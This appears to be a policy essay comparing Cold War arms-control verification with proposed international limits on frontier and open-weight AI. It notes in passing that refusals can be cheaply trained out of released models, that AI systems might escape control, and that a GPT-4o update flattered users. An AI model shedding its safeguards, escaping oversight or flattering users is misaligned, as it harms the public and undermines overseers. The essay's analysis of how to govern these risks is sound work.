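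One proposal for AI is an agency that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection, so no country would have to accuse another. That could matter a great deal, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection of another. The agency might have difficulty hiring, however, because inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

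### What happens when an agreement ends

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed the exit clauses of nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties. None of them set conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most only described how a country could leave.

Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that caps training computation and includes China and the members of NATO. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape control. If the countries could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

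Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about that long, and members would need time to stay ahead if a state that had not signed began building one. But the notice period also determines how much warning the remaining members get when one of them leaves. A departing state could prepare its data and software during those months and start a large training run on the first day it was free to do so. Since that run might take months, the others would have some time to respond.

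Members would have much less time to react if the agreement restricted modifications. A company could remove a model's refusals within hours of the agreement ending, just as New START's expiry immediately freed the United States to begin reconverting its bombers. Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare. Members could reduce the surprise by keeping inspectors in place for a year or two after the limits end, though a state that wants to leave may not want to keep the inspectors either.

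### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to Finke. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

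Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

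Evaluators inside a laboratory could check whether a company was keeping to the waiting period, which a satellite could not do. The wait would give testers and governments some time to respond to a new ability. But the plan covers leading laboratories, so it would not apply to anyone who modifies a downloaded model.

David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Anthropic could more easily afford to comply than a small competitor could, but that does not show that the measures are unnecessary. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Even if Congress passed Amodei's plan, it would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest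 open-weight models.

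## How far the treaty record applies to AI models

The four treaty cases differ from the five AI cases more in who can make a modification and what others can see than in how much the modification costs.

| Case | Modification | Cost and time | What an outsider could observe | Who could do it | How governments or developers handled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | Putting several warheads on a missile that carries one | 15 to 20 test flights for a new system, much less for a proven one | Test flights and silos, but not the warheads inside | Two governments | Type rule, visible differences, assurances about the Backfire bomber |
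| INF Treaty | Passing off a banned SS-20 as a permitted SS-25 | Unknown, but the two missiles had similar parts | Canister size, neutrons, and the missile itself if opened | The Soviet Union | Ban on the class, inspectors at bases and a factory gate |
| Cruise missiles at sea | Fitting a nuclear warhead to a conventional missile | Factory work, or a swap at sea with a future design | Radiation at close range | Two navies | Declarations, then unilateral withdrawals |
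| START and New START | Restoring converted bombers and launch tubes | About $150,000 a bomber; perhaps 13 months for 30 | Antennas on bombers, little on submarines | The US Air Force and Navy | Removal of parts, with repeat inspections until 2020 |
| Removing refusals | Training or editing a model to comply | Under $200 in one 2023 experiment; sometimes minutes | Nothing, unless the modifier publishes the result | Anyone with modest skill and hardware | No reliable control after release |
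| Models built to resist change | Restoring suppressed or missing knowledge | Little for most defences; more than 17 hours on two chips for filtered training data | Nothing | Skilled modifiers | Defences inside the model, data filtering |
| Tools and running time | Connecting software or buying more tokens | About $1 to $85 for one long attempt | Nothing in the weights; a host sees the text | Any user | Hosts' filters and limits |
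| Laws on modified models | Retraining another developer's model | Far below the European threshold for most changes | What the modifier discloses | Companies and individuals | One-third rule, duties on large developers |
| Proposed agreements | Secretly training or modifying a model | Months and thousands of chips to train; hours to modify | Large data centres, but not small clusters | States, companies and, for modifications, individuals | Proposals only |

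Stripping the refusals from an AI model is harder to monitor than refitting a B-52, because almost anyone could do it and the result is a file, which a satellite can't photograph. Only one air force has B-52s, and the refitted aircraft are visible from space.

### Telling uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends partly on how quickly an owner can convert a civilian item to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

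Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty, so an agreement needs the inspections that states are least willing to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of traits the "dead zone".

The study tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon carriers since about 1760, from firearms to satellites. It rated each one high or low on both properties. Some ratings changed over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases. The study covered failed negotiations as well as treaties.

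| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships: many agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: agreement sometimes possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

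The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

Limits on missiles became easier to negotiate when missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964. The Soviet Union was then launching satellites and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both programmes, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in silos, while space rockets were larger and used open launch pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

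By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

The theory needs adjusting because it compares military uses with civilian ones, while the treaty cases mostly involved two military roles. Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish from civilian technology, presumably because civilians have no use for them, but a nuclear Tomahawk looked like a conventional one. For AI models, it is more useful to compare permitted uses with prohibited ones.

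On that comparison, open models belong in the dead zone, because the same weights can serve a hospital or a criminal and businesses use them widely. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) apply the theory to AI and argue that the threat depends much less on the model than on its user, the information it can access and the decisions it influences. Inspectors would learn little about any of these from the weights.

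Hosted models are just as widely used, but the host can read the requests and judge many of the uses. A rival government cannot read them, and sharing them would expose customers' secrets. An agreement on hosted models would have to let the host judge the uses and prove to outsiders that it had done so honestly.

Training clusters are harder to classify. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated, but leave these technologies out of the test because they are not weapons. Daley puts clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Clusters are easy to see, but the same chips may serve research, commercial products and intelligence agencies. They are probably more like silos under a limit on the size of training runs, and more like biotechnology under a limit on the purpose of those runs.

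Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to limit military AI will fail, and suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done.

### Counting a model by its most dangerous form

SALT II counted every missile of a type by what one of them had shown in a test. A similar rule for AI would assess each model before release in the most dangerous form that someone could cheaply reach, and regulate it as if it were already in that form. It could work in four steps:

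1. A regulator sets a budget for a plausible attacker, such as $100,000.
2. Testers with full access to the weights look for the most dangerous version they can make within that budget. They remove refusals, train the model further, connect tools and allow long running times.
3. The model counts at the highest danger score that any version reaches.
4. The rules for that score apply to the original and to every version that someone could make within the budget.

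In short:

counted danger = highest score of any version that costs no more than the budget

Suppose a danger test runs from 0 to 100 and restrictions begin at 50. A new model scores 8 because it refuses most questions. Without refusals it scores 34, and after $20,000 of further training it scores 41. With tools and a long running time, the retrained version reaches 57. The regulator rates the model at 57, although the version the developer wants to publish scores 8.

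If the developer had filtered the training data and the best attack within the budget had reached only 38, the restrictions would not apply to the model. Unlike SALT II, which gave no credit for restraint, this rule rewards a developer for making reconversion difficult, provided the defence withstands the testers' attacks.

The rule depends on good tests. Both superpowers could observe a missile's flight, but a developer can avoid discovering a dangerous capability by not looking for it. The tests would therefore have to be compulsory, and the testers about as skilled as the attackers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to estimate an open-weight model's worst case rigorously.

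The threshold also needs a margin for error because tests can miss attacks. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers of open-weight models set more conservative triggers for evaluation than developers of closed models do. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so at least one leading open-weight developer accepts the principle.

An obvious objection is that the rule would restrict many harmless releases, and users would lose a model because of what a few others might do with it. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, and presumably very few of the people downloading it want to build a weapon. Tse and colleagues point out that open models let people adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect and use it where the internet is unreliable. Defenders can also use them to look for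 software flaws on their own machines.

The best reply is that a developer can correct the mistake of holding a model back, but not the mistake of publishing it too early. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have replaced every downloaded copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Restrictions also need not amount to a ban, since the developer could host the model, release it in stages or train a new version on filtered data.

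This reply is convincing if the threshold is high. The superpowers could accept SALT II's overcounting because the ceilings left them enough room, whereas a low threshold for AI would restrict many useful models. Delay also protects nobody if a competitor publishes an equivalent model first, so the rule would have to cover the leading developers in both the United States and China. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models could eventually reach the level OpenAI calls "High", in which case the rule would restrict far more releases.

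### Five other treaty methods

Requiring a visible difference works poorly for AI models. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) cites the INF Treaty as a precedent for making military models clearly different from commercial ones, partly by adding safeguards to the commercial models. But users can train those safeguards away. A watermark would be more like the fairing that marked some B-52s as cruise missile carriers, but Tse and colleagues note that users can strip watermarks too. The method needs a feature that outsiders can check and users cannot easily undo. A gap in a model's knowledge, created by filtering its training data, comes closest, though an inspector could find the gap only by testing the model.

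Banning a whole class of weapons avoids having to tell its members apart. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that several Cold War treaties limited classes of missiles because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. They suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry.

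The closest equivalent to the INF Treaty's missile ban would be a ban on publishing the weights of any model above an agreed capability. Publication is easier to observe than private modification, because people have to be able to find the files. But every country with a leading developer would have to join, and developers would have to guard their weights well, since a leak has the same effect as a release. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the message board 4chan despite the company's attempt to limit access. The ban would also give up the benefits of openness for every model above the agreed capability, whereas the missiles banned by the INF Treaty had no civilian use.

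Advanced chips are the obvious scarce component to control for AI, but controlling them helps limit only large training runs, not small modifications. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest pairing export controls on chips with controls on the most capable trained models.

Even for training, the same number of chips can produce a more capable model over time. The computation needed for a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If language models improved at that rate, a developer staying under a limit of 10²⁶ operations could, after three years, match a model that once needed 16 times that many. For modifying a model, the only scarce items may be unreleased weights and specialist training data.

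New START relied on disabling weapons and letting inspectors return to check them. Lamberth and Scharre point out that with software, a state could install an update as soon as the inspectors left. They suggest devices that report every change, or hardware that fixes the permitted behaviour. A reporting device could cause a dangerous false alarm if a routine update just before a conflict looked like an attempt to break out of the treaty. Repeat inspections might work for a hosted model, with inspectors checking that the filters still run and that the weights in use match the ones they tested. But inspectors would have to find every copy, which is impossible for a published model.

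AI companies already make declarations, such as safety frameworks and their own test results, without outside verification. A broader set of promises may come from a process that began in April 2026, when more than 100 experts met in Pacific Grove, California. The organisers later issued seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological security. Shaw and colleagues, who belong to the centre that organised the meeting, report that several leading AI companies have endorsed continuing the process.

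Declarations work only when the parties gain little from lying or have reason to fear the response. Lamberth and Scharre think that fear of retaliation in kind restrains states more than a treaty's legal status does. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This is mildly encouraging for promises between the United States and China or among a few large companies. But someone who downloads a model anonymously has made no promise and doesn't need to fear retaliation in kind.

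### Copies, recall and private modifiers

Restoring 30 bombers costs roughly 30 times as much as restoring one. For models, nearly all the cost is in the first modification:

cost of n converted weapons ≈ n × cost of one conversion

cost of n modified models ≈ cost of one modification + n × cost of a copy

Arms treaties could tolerate a few undetected violations because a handful of extra missiles rarely changed the military balance. A monitor of open models would have to catch the first modified copy before its maker shared it, because further copies cost very little. If removing a model's refusals costs $200 and each copy costs one cent, a million modified copies cost $10,200, or about a cent each.

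Catching a violation after a model has been copied would not help much. A state caught with banned missiles can destroy them under inspection, but nobody can collect all the copies of a model. Daley makes a similar point about prohibited training runs. Inspectors who discover one after someone has copied the model learn what happened too late to prevent it. The original developer cannot fix the problem with an update either, because users decide whether to install it.

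Treaties bind governments, and in the four treaty cases governments owned the weapons. A state could sincerely comply with an agreement on models and still be unable to stop its citizens from modifying them. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk with the largest open models, but that will help only until smaller models become as capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones.

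Physical evidence is also scarce for AI models. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles, and inspectors found processed uranium at three suspected sites in Iran by testing samples. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Baker nevertheless reads the nuclear record favourably. He divides the agreements into those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian forces, and those banning tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail. Early inspection agreements focused on sites that states had declared, and inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

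Baker concludes that rules on large training runs could be about as manageable as nuclear limits, if governments prepare. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a modest first system that they could strengthen later.

The treaty record provides only limited reassurance, because few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under the strongest verification systems, and a successful secret violation would not appear in the record. In the main case of alleged cheating, the United States made its accusation public about five years after Russia began developing a missile. Baker examined agreements that states had reached, while Vaynman and Volpe also included negotiations that failed. The two studies are compatible, because verification may have worked well mainly for the technologies on which states could agree to it.

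Politics also affected how strict verification was. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification systems of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team attributes the high scores to symmetry between two powers with equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. The scores came from a two-day research event and depend on weights the team chose, so small differences mean little. But Baker's examples from the superpower treaties seem to have come from unusually favourable conditions. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting than on deep access.

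*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is developing quickly and unpredictably. They add that private companies do much of the work and that governments disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because learning that a treaty method would fail is also useful. This is a good reason to study the treaties, but it doesn't show that their methods are likely to work for AI.

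Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI. They call it a category error to count and cap AI like a weapon, because one model can write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in a day "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument, which should still be judged on its merits. They also expect China to cheat, and would rather the United States denied it advanced chips.

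The argument is right about finished models, as the evidence on tools shows. It is much weaker against limits on large training runs, which require a change in inventory, including thousands of chips, a building and a power supply. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking chips, and they describe how buyers evade the present controls through alleged fraud and rented computers. If governments could track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they could probably also count many of them for a treaty. Either policy could work despite some evasion, because a large training run needs a great many chips working together.

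The critics' case is strongest against Baker's advice to start small and improve. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors, expanded to all declared facilities and gained stronger powers after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had nearly built a bomb. They could learn from missing Iraq's program because Iraq had not yet finished a bomb. Inspectors of training clusters might also be able to learn from mistakes, since they could miss one training run and still catch the next. With open-weight models, however, the first serious failure could leave a dangerous model permanently in circulation.
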